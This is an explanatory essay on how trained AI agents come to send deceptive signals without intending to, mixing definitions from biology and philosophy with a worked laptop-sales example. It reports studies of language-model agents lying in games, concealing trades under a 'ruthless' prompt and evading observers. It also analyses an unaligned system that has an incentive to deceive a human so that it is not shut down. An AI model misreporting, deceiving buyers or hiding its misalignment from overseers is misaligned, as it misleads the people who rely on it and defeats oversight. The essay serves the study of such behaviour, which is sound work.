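# How AI agents learn to mislead each other and people without intending to

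## Learning agents, signals and two meanings of deception

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and improves because people train it or select it for its performance. Some agents play games, some steer robots, and some answer customers in writing. Other agents and people get information from what an agent does, and that information can be misleading. In several kinds of experiment, agents have come to send false or misleading signals although nobody programmed them to deceive and some were far too simple to have any notion of what others believe. The subject draws on machine learning and on biology, which has long studied deceptive signals in animals. It matters outside the laboratory because people buy, sell and make other decisions based on what such agents report.

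Deception sounds like something one must intend, which makes unintended deception puzzling. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a program that tosses two coins. One decides whether it will trade shares on inside information, and the other decides whether it will admit to the trade. In a quarter of the runs, the program announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Anyone who saw only such a run would take the program for a crooked trader. But the two tosses are independent, and the program produces the opposite falsehood, a confession to a trade that never happened, just as often. Nothing in the program selects the false report for its effect on the user's beliefs or for any benefit to the program.

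Training reinforces whatever behavior raised the agent's score. If false reports score better than true ones, they become more frequent and cluster where they raise the score, unlike the coins' errors, which fall evenly in both directions. The agent may still have no concept of a lie.

### How an agent learns

Suppose a shop uses an agent to sell second-hand laptops. For each laptop, the agent receives a test result and writes a description, which a buyer reads before deciding whether to buy. The rule the agent uses to turn the test result into a description is its *policy*. In a modern system the policy is usually a neural network, so training adjusts a large set of numbers that nobody writes by hand. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the agent to increase, here a commission on every sale.

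Training is a loop. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action by its current policy and receives a reward, and from time to time an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. In the notation of Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest value of

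$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t the action, r the reward for that step, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The 𝔼 stands for an average over everything that chance might do. The formula has a place for what happened and none for whether a description was true or what the buyer believed. If calling a worn-out laptop good sells it, the commission arrives all the same.

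*Multi-agent learning* is training in which each agent's results depend on what other agents do. A selling agent that describes its laptops honestly may do well among honest competitors but badly among boastful ones. In *self-play*, the other agents are copies of the one in training. A poker program can play millions of hands this way, and a large bet on a weak hand will sometimes make the opposing copy fold. *Selection over generations* can work without step-by-step rewards. The shop could start with a hundred selling agents with random policies, keep the ten that sold the most, copy those with small random changes, and repeat. Insects that look like leaves evolved in a similar way, without needing any beliefs about birds.

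### Signals and the two meanings

A *signal* is anything an agent does, or withholds, that someone else responds to. The *sender* gives the signal, and the *receiver*, which may be another agent or a person, acts on it. Signals matter most when the sender has *private information*, something it can observe but the receiver cannot, like the laptop's test result.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*. The players were language-model agents, which are large language models that pursue a task over several steps. Each player learns its own role in private. Most are crew members with tasks to finish, and a few are impostors who win by killing crew members without getting caught. The crew have to vote on whom to throw out, based on little more than what they saw and what the others tell them.

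"Deception" has two meanings in this field. *Intentional deception* is deliberately causing someone to believe something false. *Functional deception* is sending a false or misleading signal that benefits the sender through its effect on the receiver, whether or not the sender intends to mislead.

Shkolnikov uses "deceit" only for the intentional kind, in which a system misrepresents what it knows with the intent both to mislead and to achieve some objective, though the objective may come from outside. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), uses the functional meaning and sets aside the question of intention. Under its definition, signals are deceptive if they lead a receiver to wrong beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. A false signal that brings the sender no systematic benefit is an *error*. The coins produce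 errors, as does a selling agent that mixes up its test sheets and calls good laptops bad as often as it calls bad ones good.

### An early statement of the claim

In 2020 Heather Roff, then a senior research analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argued that agents could deceive without intent. She wrote her essay, *AI Deception: When Your Artificial Intelligence Learns to Lie*, for a project of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, and the magazine IEEE Spectrum published it. She observed that much of the work on AI and deception at that time dealt with people who fool machines, for instance with a stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Roff asked instead what an agent might learn by itself.

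Roff argues that to intend to deceive, an agent needs a theory of mind, meaning some understanding of itself and an ability to reason about what others want and how they may behave. The agents of 2020 lacked one, but she holds that machines can deceive even when no person intends it. In systems of several agents, she writes, some can learn deceptive behaviour without really understanding what deception is. The behaviour may be as simple as hiding a resource or giving false information to reach a goal.

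She sorts the behaviour into acts of commission, where the agent sends misinformation, and acts of omission, where it withholds something or hides. Agents in cyber defence might learn to send false signals, and swarms of robots might learn to escape an enemy's sensors. A poorly specified tax assistant might leave income off a return to reduce the chance that its user owes anything. The tax assistant is the most instructive example because it might file a false return without being told to, as a way to meet its goal of a low tax bill.

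These examples illustrate what could happen, and the essay reports no experiment. Roff was also writing about far weaker systems than today's. She described AI as "relatively narrow in scope" and said it could be "rather stupid in some ways". Her central claim still applies to stronger systems, since it never depended on the agents being clever, but the premise that agents have no theory of mind is now more doubtful. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) reports that language models show substantial theory-of-mind ability on benchmark tasks, and notes that researchers still dispute how robust the ability is. One can probably assume that a very small network has no intent to deceive, but for a language-model agent that assumption now needs to be tested.

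Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, add misdirection to commission and omission. In misdirection, every statement is true but the emphasis misleads. They built a system of language models that advised other agents in a text adventure game and steered them towards choices that went against those agents' own values and goals. In 88.5% of the successful deceptions, the advice was true but slanted. This figure comes from one purpose-built system and may not carry over to agents that learn on their own. However, the impostors in Milkowski and Weninger's games also seldom told outright falsehoods and mostly made vague or hedged remarks. The selling agent can write that a dying battery is in good condition (commission), leave the battery out (omission), or write three accurate sentences about the new screen (misdirection).

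### Where the deception comes from

An agent can show functional deception because a designer trains it to deceive, because someone prompts it to, or as a by-product of pursuing another goal. Evidence for one of these causes is poor evidence for another, so it matters which one an experiment shows.

Cao and colleagues train for deception openly. They have in mind something like a truck that carries cash through a city and should not give away where it is going. In their simulated grid worlds the agent travels to a destination while an observer, which sees only the opening part of the route, guesses where the trip will end. Afterwards the observer receives the whole route and the true destination and updates its model, and the agent receives the observer's guess. The reward in this problem has the form

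$$\mathcal{L}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, b_t)$$

and the added term b_t is the observer's belief about the agent's true goal. The ordinary reward has no such term. Here the designers reward the agent for the state of somebody else's belief (in practice for the observer's stated guess, since the agent cannot read the belief directly). Older methods for hiding a destination fail as the observer learns. The method that Cao and colleagues propose, which also trains the agent's starting policy to anticipate how the observer will learn, kept the deception going in their tests.

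Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) use a less clear-cut design in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*. After each episode they fit a simple predictive model to the agent's moves and penalise the agent in proportion to the model's accuracy. In outline, the final reward is R − λA, where R is the task reward, A is the model's accuracy and λ is the weight of the penalty. They call the resulting deception emergent because nobody scripted the evasive moves. That term seems generous, since the penalty is there to produce evasion, and the work belongs with deception that designers train for. It is also doubtful how much of it is deception in either sense, because an opponent can fail to predict an agent without believing anything false.

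An instruction can shape a language-model agent's behaviour much as a reward does. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), agents manage an investment portfolio under one of four system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. The "ethical" prompt tells them to act lawfully and avoid deception, and the "neutral" one to make sound investment decisions. The "profit-maximizing" prompt puts returns and the firm's survival first. The "ruthless" prompt tells them to maximise the objective even when this may require deceptive or unethical behaviour. An agent that conceals a trade under the ruthless prompt has done roughly what it was told. Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may form a false belief, but the strategy came from the script. An assigned role can have much the same effect. An *Among Us* impostor needs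 no order to lie, because it has a goal that it can hardly reach honestly.

By-product deception occurs when an agent misleads others even though neither its reward nor its prompt refers to misleading anyone. Roff's tax assistant would be an example, and so would the selling agent if the commission alone led it to praise bad laptops. Clean evidence of by-product deception is scarcer than the amount of research on AI deception might suggest. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* that existing studies of language models typically induce the deception themselves, by giving the model a hidden objective through a prompt or extra training.

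Some newer work compares prompted and unprompted behaviour. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, contains 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a neutral version and a version designed to induce deception. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents, all running on gpt-5-mini, compete in a game where they can raid each other's resources and where everyone loses if they exhaust a shared biosphere. The agents announce whom they will attack next, if anyone, and in some runs the prompt permits lying. Their announcements didn't always match their actions even without that permission, and mismatches were more frequent with it.

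So the prompt seems to have amplified a behaviour that was already there. But the comparison is loose, because a permission is weaker than a request and a "lie" in this game means only that an agent's later action differed from its announcement. An agent that announced an attack in good faith, then saw its neighbours' new strength and changed its mind, would count as a liar.

Shkolnikov stresses a further difficulty with language models. Even with an innocent prompt, a model may reproduce or recombine deceptive patterns from its training text, in which case that text served as a script. An agent that starts from random numbers and has never processed a sentence has no such script. If it sends misleading signals, and its designers did not reward them for being misleading, the explanation must be what the agent gained from the way receivers responded.

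## When a signal is deceptive although nobody intends it

Biologists encountered deception without intent long before anyone trained an AI agent. When a male firefly of the genus *Photinus* flashes for a mate, a female of another genus, *Photuris*, may answer with the flash of a *Photinus* female, wait for him to arrive and eat him. She presumably has no view about what the male believes. Natural selection kept the false flash because males flew towards it. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017), a philosophical account of such cases, lists many more. The western hog-nosed snake behaves like a venomous species and, if that fails to put off a predator, plays dead and gives off a smell of decay. Fiddler crabs that have lost a claw grow a weaker one that looks much the same, and sometimes use it to frighten rivals.

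The biologists Searcy and Nowicki, in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), gave a definition that fits such animals and that later work on AI has borrowed. A signal is deceptive if:

- a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller;
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X;
- X is not the case.

For the fireflies, Y is the flash and X is "a *Photinus* female is here". The male's approach would be appropriate if X were true, and it brings the *Photuris* female a meal. The definition requires no beliefs or intentions. It also determines X from the receiver's behavior, which will matter when the signal is a true sentence.

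Searcy and Nowicki define reliability separately. A signal is reliable if some feature of it correlates consistently with a fact about the signaller or its surroundings, and receivers benefit from knowing that fact. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) applied the biologists' definition to AI systems. They chose not to call every unreliable signal deceptive, because that would make a harmless remark of no use to anyone a deception. "Reliable" and "deceptive" are not opposites either, as the laptop shop example shows once we add numbers.

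### The laptop example in numbers

| Laptop | Share of stock | How often the agent writes "good" | Buyer's result from buying | Agent's commission on a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | always | +10 | 1 |
| Bad | 40% | at rate q | −20 | 1 |

The buyer buys only when the description is "good", and nobody gains anything from an unsold laptop. The *misreport rate*, q, is the share of bad laptops that the agent calls good. Here we take q as given, though training can raise it because a false "good" earns the same commission as a true one.

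How much should a buyer trust the word? The agent writes "good" for all of the good laptops, which make up 0.6 of the stock, and for a fraction q of the bad ones, which make up 0.4. The probability that a laptop is good, given that the agent calls it good, is therefore

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{“good”}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4q}$$

With q = 0, the probability that a laptop the agent calls good really is good is 1. With q = 0.25, the agent calls 70 out of a hundred laptops good, of which 60 are good and 10 are bad, so the probability is 60/70, or 0.857. With q = 1, the agent calls every laptop good and the probability is 0.6, the same as before the buyer read anything.

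At q = 0.25 the buyers of those 70 laptops gain 60 × 10 − 10 × 20 = 400 in total. Without descriptions they would do best to buy nothing, because buying all 100 would lose them 200. So "good" is a reliable signal in the biologists' sense, and buyers are right to heed it. But each of the ten false descriptions is deceptive, because the laptop is bad, buying it would be appropriate if it were good, and the purchase earns the agent 1. Buyers act on these descriptions because most laptops described as "good" are good.

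### Silence and true statements

Kenton and colleagues changed one part of the definition, so that what the receiver registers may include the withholding of a signal. Searcy and Nowicki had left this out because researchers mostly speak of deceptive withholding where they expect cooperation, and few expect animals to cooperate in a fight or a courtship. People do want an AI system to cooperate with them. Suppose the selling agent normally warns of a dying battery but leaves the warning out for a quarter of the laptops that need it. Buyers learn to read silence as "the battery is fine", so leaving out the warning has the same effect as falsely reporting "good".

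An agent that never mentions batteries is a harder case. It is silent about every laptop's battery, so buyers can't infer anything about a particular one from its silence. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (2019) agree with most philosophers that this keeps buyers in the dark but doesn't deceive them, because deception requires misleading someone. Artiga and Paternotte take a wider view, on which keeping someone from learning a fact can also count as deception. The narrower view seems better for the shop. On the wider view, every description short of a full technical report would be suspect. Also, a buyer who knows that the agent never discusses batteries can ask somebody else.

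True sentences can mislead in the same way as false ones. Let the agent drop the word "good" and write three accurate sentences about the new screen, for every good laptop and for a quarter of the bad ones. If buyers respond to the sentences as they did to the word, the arithmetic stays the same. A laptop with that description is good with probability 0.857, and ten buyers in every seventy go home with a bad one. The biologists' conditions give the same verdict too, because X is whatever would make the purchase appropriate, and a fine screen on a dying machine would not. (For a buyer who only wants a screen, the purchase is appropriate and there is no deception.)

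A definition of deception that required a false proposition would miss this case. *AI Deception*, the 2025 survey, criticises such "semantic" definitions for this reason. It adds that they can hardly separate deception from hallucination, a language model's fluent but unfounded output, since both can involve false sentences.

### When a signal moves the buyer the wrong way

The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the idea of a misleading signal measurable in his 2010 book *Signals*. In his account a signal carries information about a state of the world if it changes that state's probability. Artiga and Paternotte give the measure as

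$$I(m, s) = \log_2 \frac{P(s \mid m)}{P(s)}$$

where m is the message and s the state. The result is positive if the message makes the state more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and zero if it changes nothing. A message is *misinformation* if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. Skyrms speaks of deception when a sender transmits misinformation systematically and benefits "at the expense of the receiver".

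When the agent calls a bad laptop good at q = 0.25, the buyer's probability that it is bad falls from 0.4 to 0.143, so I is about −1.49 bits for the true state and +0.51 bits for the false one. The agent earns 1 and the buyer loses 20, whereas both would have got nothing had the buyer known the truth. The signal is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's account as well.

At q = 1, the word "good" no longer changes any probability, so by this measure the most dishonest policy possible misinforms nobody. This result assumes that the buyer's probabilities already fit the agent's policy. A newcomer who trusts every description is certain that the laptop is good, and is wrong 40% of the time. Anyone using the measure therefore has to specify whether it uses the probabilities of a buyer who has learned how this agent behaves or those of a buyer whose expectations come from somewhere more honest. The newcomer's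 probabilities are often more realistic for people who deal with a selling agent once or twice in their lives.

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that deception means sending a misleading signal and benefiting from it, but they think his test counts too many signals as misleading. In their counterexample, a ball is hidden under one of three cups. A player lifts the third cup and finds nothing. The ball is now equally likely to be under either of the other two, so the probability that it is under the remaining wrong cup has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. By Skyrms's test, the player has received misinformation, even though the player has only ruled out a false possibility.

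This problem doesn't show up in the laptop example because there are only two states, and whatever raises the probability of one lowers that of the other. Suppose the shop instead stocks equal numbers of nearly new, worn and dead machines, and the agent writes "it works" for the nearly new and the worn. When a buyer reads this about a worn machine, the probability they give to its being nearly new rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Skyrms would call that misinformation, but Fallis and Lewis would not, because the probability that the machine is worn has risen just as much and the buyer has learned that it isn't dead. They propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Formal epistemologists still argue over how to measure accuracy, but their proposed measures agree on this case.

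Under this correction, a vague description that leaves the buyer better informed than before, but less well informed than the agent could have made them, would no longer be deceptive. Many of the impostors' hedged remarks in *Among Us* might be of this kind, so we would need to know how they shifted the crew's suspicions before counting them as deceptive. The correction also undoes one of Skyrms's conclusions. Skyrms challenged Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible with a three-state game in which, by his test, every signal deceives and the arrangement is still stable. Fallis and Lewis reply that each signal in that game only rules out a possibility and misleads nobody.

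Their own test implies that the standard example of animal deception stops being deception once male fireflies have adapted to the mimics. The flash then correctly indicates that a female of one kind or the other is near, and it doesn't change the ratio between the two kinds. In 2019 they accepted this awkward result, though they allowed that the predator was sneaky. Later, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offered a new account of what a signal's content is, under which the mimicry does mislead. They seem more confident that the firefly deceives than that any of the formulas is right.

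### Benefit, function and error

These definitions count a signal as deceptive only if the sender benefits, which separates deception from error. Kenton and colleagues find this distinction useful in practice because designers decide what benefits the system and can try to change that. Designers may never eliminate all errors, which have many causes, including chance.

Now suppose that the shop's testing device is faulty and passes one bad laptop in four. The agent writes "good" when the device reports a pass and "bad" otherwise. The probability that a laptop described as "good" is good is still 0.857, and the agent still collects ten extra commissions per hundred laptops. Each false description is deceptive if we read the conditions of Kenton and colleagues literally, because the buyer's response benefits the agent. But the agent cannot tell the wrongly passed laptops from the good ones,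 and a different commission would not help it do so, so somebody has to fix the device.

A benefit to the sender matters because it can show that a misleading signal is no accident, since selection or learning will reinforce a signal that the sender gains from. Skyrms measures the gain against what the sender would have got from a fully informed receiver, but Fallis and Lewis show that a gain over that baseline does not guarantee reinforcement. In one of their games, a misleading message earns the sender 4, while the sender would have got 0 if the receiver were fully informed. However, an uninformative message would earn 12, and the sender's average in that state is 4.5, so under a learning process that favours above-average messages, the sender would gradually stop using the misleading one.

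With a working test device, the selling agent's false descriptions pass this stricter test. Calling a bad laptop "good" earns the agent 1, and calling it "bad" earns 0. The average at q = 0.25 is 0.25, which is less than "good" earns, so learning strengthens the false description. The agent would not do better by saying nothing about any laptop, because buyers would then stay away.

Under the survey's definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, the action is rational given the receiver's belief, and that belief does not match what the signaller itself believes. The last condition rules out the case of the faulty device, because the agent also had information that the laptop was good. But it also makes a definition that was meant to avoid questions about minds depend on what the system believes. We can treat the selling agent's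 test result as its belief, but we have no such substitute for a large language model. "Potential" gain is also so broad, since it may be long-term and indirect, that one could find some for almost any statement.

Experimenters will find more use for the three observable marks that *AI Deception* proposes for telling deception from a hallucination that happens to benefit the signaler. The signal becomes more likely as its payoff rises, it recurs in similar situations and grows stronger over time, and an intervention shows that it changes what the receiver believes and does. In the shop, one could double the commission on some laptops and retrain. If q rises for those laptops, the commission is driving the false descriptions. If the faulty device causes them, q stays at 0.25 whatever the commission.

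Artiga and Paternotte would remove benefit and harm from the definition. In their account, something is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or to keep information from them, and it succeeds. By "function" they mean the effect that explains why the thing exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. If training strengthened the false "good" because misinformed buyers paid, then misinforming buyers is part of its function. This holds even if one says that its function is to sell laptops and the misinformation is only a means, because a bad laptop sells only if the buyer is misinformed.

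On this account, whether an agent deceives depends on its history. An untrained agent with random settings that happens to call a quarter of the bad laptops good isn't deceiving anyone yet, even though it collects the commissions, while a trained agent with exactly the same outputs is. That seems right, but a shop that bought its agent from somebody else may have no way to check how the agent came to behave as it does.

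The definitions differ more sharply on white lies. Suppose a buyer works at a desk and doesn't need a strong battery, but would still turn down a laptop with a weak one. The agent writes that the battery is sound, and the buyer takes the laptop and is happy with it. Skyrms would not count this as deception, because the buyer is no worse off. Kenton and colleagues would, because their definition does not depend on whether the receiver gains or loses. They want to know about every untrue statement an AI system makes, including the kind ones.

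Artiga and Paternotte go further and argue that a deception may harm the deceiver. People do tell lies that hurt themselves a little and help others a lot. Artiga and Paternotte found no real case in animals, so they invented one in which a bird detects a new predator and gives its existing alarm call for a different one. The call saves the flock but draws attention to the caller. Trained agents could in principle do something similar if the reward went to a team. An agent might talk a buyer out of a good laptop and lose its own commission so that a colleague could sell a more expensive one. Whether the "sender" benefits then depends on whether we count the agent or the team as the sender.

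They also object that much mimicry, such as a sea dragon's resemblance to seaweed, involves no signal in the biologists' strict sense, because the receiver never evolved to respond to it. This objection doesn't apply if *signal* is used broadly, to mean anything a receiver responds to. *Deception as Mimicry*, a later defence of their theory, argues more generally that signalling games suggest the wrong kind of answer to the question of what deception is. That criticism also applies to the laptop example, which is a signalling game and can at best make the disagreements precise. Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, applies the idea of function to people, arguing that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, even if the person did not mean to.

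For trained agents, the most workable position lies between these views. The sender's benefit remains a criterion because it can be measured, but it counts only if it helps explain why the agent keeps sending the signal. Misreports from the faulty device are then errors, while those caused by the commission are deception, even if both occur at the same rate.

Kenton and colleagues define a benefit to a program in two ways. Under the first definition, a response benefits the system if it brings a higher training reward. Under the second, it benefits the system if it serves the goal that best explains the system's behaviour in situations unlike its training. The two usually agree. But suppose that satisfied buyers always sent a thank-you note during training, and the agent learned to pursue the notes. In a new branch, visitors thank it for its descriptions but never buy, and it goes on calling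 bad laptops good. These descriptions are errors if the benefit is commission, but deception if the benefit is thank-you notes. The training reward is a sensible first test because the designers wrote it down, which makes it much easier to establish than an inferred goal. It is a poor guide when the agent has learned some other goal, but that goal is difficult to infer because several may fit the same behaviour.

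### An incentive to deceive

One can also ask whether an agent's situation gives it a reason to deceive, before it has sent anything. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, defined such an incentive without mentioning beliefs. They work with games at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by changing only their own policy, and they build the definition in steps:

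- The sender has an *incentive to influence* the receiver's decision if some policy that is worse for the sender would have led to a different decision, once the receiver had adapted to it.
- It has an *incentive to signal* a fact if that influence disappears in an altered game where the receiver sees the fact directly.
- It has an *incentive to deceive* if, in addition, the receiver decides differently from how they would decide on seeing the fact.

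In the paper's main example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and only the system can observe which type it is. The system chooses whether to help, and then a human chooses whether to shut it down. An aligned system gains 1 point by helping, while an unaligned one loses 1. Either type gains 10 points if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. In the equilibrium under study, the system always helps and the human never shuts it down. A human who could see the system's type would shut down every unaligned system, so an unaligned system has an incentive to deceive.

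The shop at q = 0.25 is not at an equilibrium, since the agent could earn more by raising q. But Ward and colleagues also define a *truthful policy*, under which the receiver acts just as if they had seen the fact, and that test applies. Buyers who saw the test results would buy 60 laptops in a hundred, but with the agent's descriptions they buy 70, so the policy is not truthful. Ward and colleagues prove that a truthful policy is best for the receiver if the sender affects the receiver's payoff only through the receiver's decision. That holds in the shop, where buyers gain 600 from every hundred laptops under a truthful policy and 400 at q = 0.25.

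This definition covers more cases than the others. In another of their examples, an AI system is rewarded for accurately predicting where a diamond is, and it gives the position in coordinates so precise that its human operator cannot understand them and has to guess whether the diamond is still in the vault. The system gains nothing from a wrong guess, so this would not count as deception under the benefit condition of Kenton and colleagues. For Ward and colleagues, the system has an incentive to deceive, as a side effect. Their definition also covers a system that withholds an intelligence report it has never read.

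Ward and colleagues see the definition's breadth as useful where safety is critical, because a guarantee against deception in this sense would cover nearly everything, but as a weakness where one wants to describe exactly what an agent is doing. They consider distinguishing a *truthful* agent, which accurately signals the facts, from an *honest* one, which accurately signals its own observations. The selling agent with the faulty device is honest but not truthful. Under a definition based on honesty, neither that agent nor the system with the unread report would count as deceptive. But Ward and colleagues warn that honesty gives weaker assurance, since a system might satisfy some definitions of it by manipulating its own beliefs.

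## How reward makes a truthful signal misleading

Training on commission can raise the selling agent's misreport rate, q, from near zero. At first the agent's descriptions are informative, so buyers learn to follow them, which makes false descriptions profitable. Eventually the agent writes a false description by chance, and training reinforces that behavior because it earned a commission.

### How a signal becomes worth following

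*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys experiments in which agents develop informative signals without starting from any language. In one game, a sender sees two photographs, say of a dog and a car, with one marked as the target. It sends a single symbol to a receiver, which sees both photographs without the mark and has to pick one. Both agents get a reward if the receiver picks the target. The symbols mean nothing at the start, and nobody tells the agents how to use them, yet after many rounds the receiver usually picks correctly. A common training rule for such games, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely when a positive reward follows it.

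*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses mathematically how such a process starts. In its model, a sender observes a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message, and a receiver, who always knows the sender's current policy, tries to choose an action as close as possible to the number. Suppose both want the same action but the messages are random, so the receiver ignores them. If the sender then happens to use one message slightly more often when the number is high, the receiver responds to that message with a slightly higher action. The higher action benefits the sender when the number is high and hurts it when the number is low, so the sender learns to use the message more for high numbers and less for low ones. Calvano and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times with 21 possible numbers, starting from meaningless messages. Every run ended with at least 98%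 of the benefit that perfect communication would bring.

The selling agent can skip this stage because it writes English, and buyers arrive knowing what "good" means.

### How false descriptions earn more

Suppose the shop first trains its agent to imitate a careful clerk, so that it calls only one bad laptop in a hundred good, and then switches to training on commission. As long as buyers follow the word "good", the agent sells all the good laptops, which are 0.6 of the stock, and a fraction q of the bad ones, which are 0.4. Its expected reward per laptop is

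$$J(q) = 0.6 + 0.4q$$

Training does not set q directly. It adjusts the numbers inside the policy, and here a single number θ can stand for all of them. The usual way to turn such a number into a probability is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

This curve has slope q(1 − q), so by the chain rule

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.4\,q(1-q)$$

The gradient is positive for every q between 0 and 1. As long as buyers follow the word, a higher θ always brings more commission, so training would not start lowering θ at any misreport rate.

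The agent doesn't need this formula, because REINFORCE works from individual sales. Four laptops in ten are bad. When the agent calls a bad one good, which it does with probability q, the laptop sells, the reward is 1, and REINFORCE raises θ by an amount proportional to 1 − q. When the agent writes "bad", nothing sells, the reward is 0 and θ doesn't change. The average change is therefore proportional to 0.4 × q × (1 − q), which is the gradient again. The agent learns only from misreporting, which it first does by accident. An agent with q at exactly 0 would never discover that misreporting is rewarded, but policies of this kind give every description at least a small probability.

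| Misreport rate q | Agent's reward per laptop, if buyers follow "good" | Gradient | Buyer's result per laptop offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.604 | 0.004 | +5.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.075 | +4 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.100 | +2 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.019 | −1.6 |

The misreport rate rises slowly at first because the gradient at the top of the table is small. If θ follows the average gradient with a step size of 0.1 per laptop, the agent needs about 2,400 laptops to go from a misreport rate of 1% to 10%, then only about 450 more to reach 75%. A shop that checked after 2,000 laptops would find the agent calling only 4% of the bad ones good, and might conclude that commission does no harm.

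The derivation has no term for what the buyer believes. A bad laptop sells only to someone who expects a good one, but that belief affects the agent only through the sale. If a share f of buyers acts on the description and the rest never buy, the reward becomes f(0.6 + 0.4q) and the gradient becomes 0.4f·q(1 − q). So the more buyers trust the descriptions, the more strongly training pushes towards misreporting, even if the agent has no representation of trust. An agent might also aim to mislead, but q would rise in the same way without that aim.

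### What happens when buyers adapt

For each laptop on offer, a buyer who follows the descriptions gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 20 with probability 0.4q. The average result is 6 − 8q, so following them is profitable on average only when q is below 0.75. When q is 0.75, a laptop described as good has a two-in-three chance of being good, so the gains of 10 and losses of 20 cancel out on average.

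Training keeps raising q at the threshold of 0.75, where the gradient is still 0.075, because the training rule credits each commission to the description that earned it and does not count the customers who stay away later. Once q passes the threshold, buyers notice and sales stop. For every hundred laptops, the agent now misses the 60 commissions that honest descriptions would have earned, and buyers miss a gain of 600. With f = 0 the gradient is zero, so training does not bring q back down, and if a few curious buyers return, q rises again.

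Game theory predicts the same outcome for a single encounter, without any learning. The descriptions are *cheap talk*, meaning that the agent can give any of them without penalty, they bind nobody, and the buyer cannot check them. If one description were more likely to lead to a sale than another, the agent would use it for every laptop, so in equilibrium all the descriptions it uses must sell equally well. The probabilities of a good laptop after each description must average 0.6, so at least one description leaves the probability at 0.6 or below, where a rational buyer declines. Since that description sells nothing and all of them sell equally well, none of them leads to a sale.

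Economists call it *babbling* when messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that babbling is always one equilibrium of a cheap-talk game. If training ends with a useless communication channel, it has converged to the wrong equilibrium, and a better learning algorithm will not fix that. The paper's remedy is a device that steers the agents to a better equilibrium. The shop has no better equilibrium, at least for single encounters, so it would have to change the game.

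Whether trade collapses depends on how many of the laptops are good. If 70% were good, buying without knowing which ones were good would bring an average of +1, so people would still buy regardless of what the agent wrote, even though the descriptions would be just as uninformative.

### When the sender can commit to a rule

The outcome changes if the sender chooses and announces a reporting rule in advance and cannot depart from it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out what such a sender should do. In its example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible chooses what kind of investigation to run and must by law report the full result. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent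 ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, but acquitting the defendants it points to would be no more accurate.

The shop could do something similar with a machine that tests and labels each laptop without the agent being able to interfere. The shop announces that the machine passes every good laptop and three-quarters of the bad ones, so q = 0.75. Buyers are then indifferent between buying a laptop that passes and not buying it. If they buy when indifferent, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, the shop sells 90 laptops in a hundred. It would sell 60 if the machine passed only good laptops. An agent that cannot commit to a labeling rule sells none once buyers have learned how it labels laptops.

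Commitment therefore makes the trade possible, but the seller takes all the benefit, since buyers do no better on average than if they bought nothing. It also doesn't make every label true. Buyers who know the rule have accurate expectations overall, yet 30 of the 90 who buy get a bad laptop. In each of those cases, the label raised the buyer's estimate of the probability of a good laptop from 0.6 to 0.67. These 30 labels still meet the biologists' conditions for deception.

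The reward-trained sender in Calvano and colleagues' model cannot commit to a way of signaling. When it tries a different message, the receiver cannot tell that this is an experiment and responds as usual, so the sender learns how much reward it gets from changing its message when the receiver doesn't expect it.

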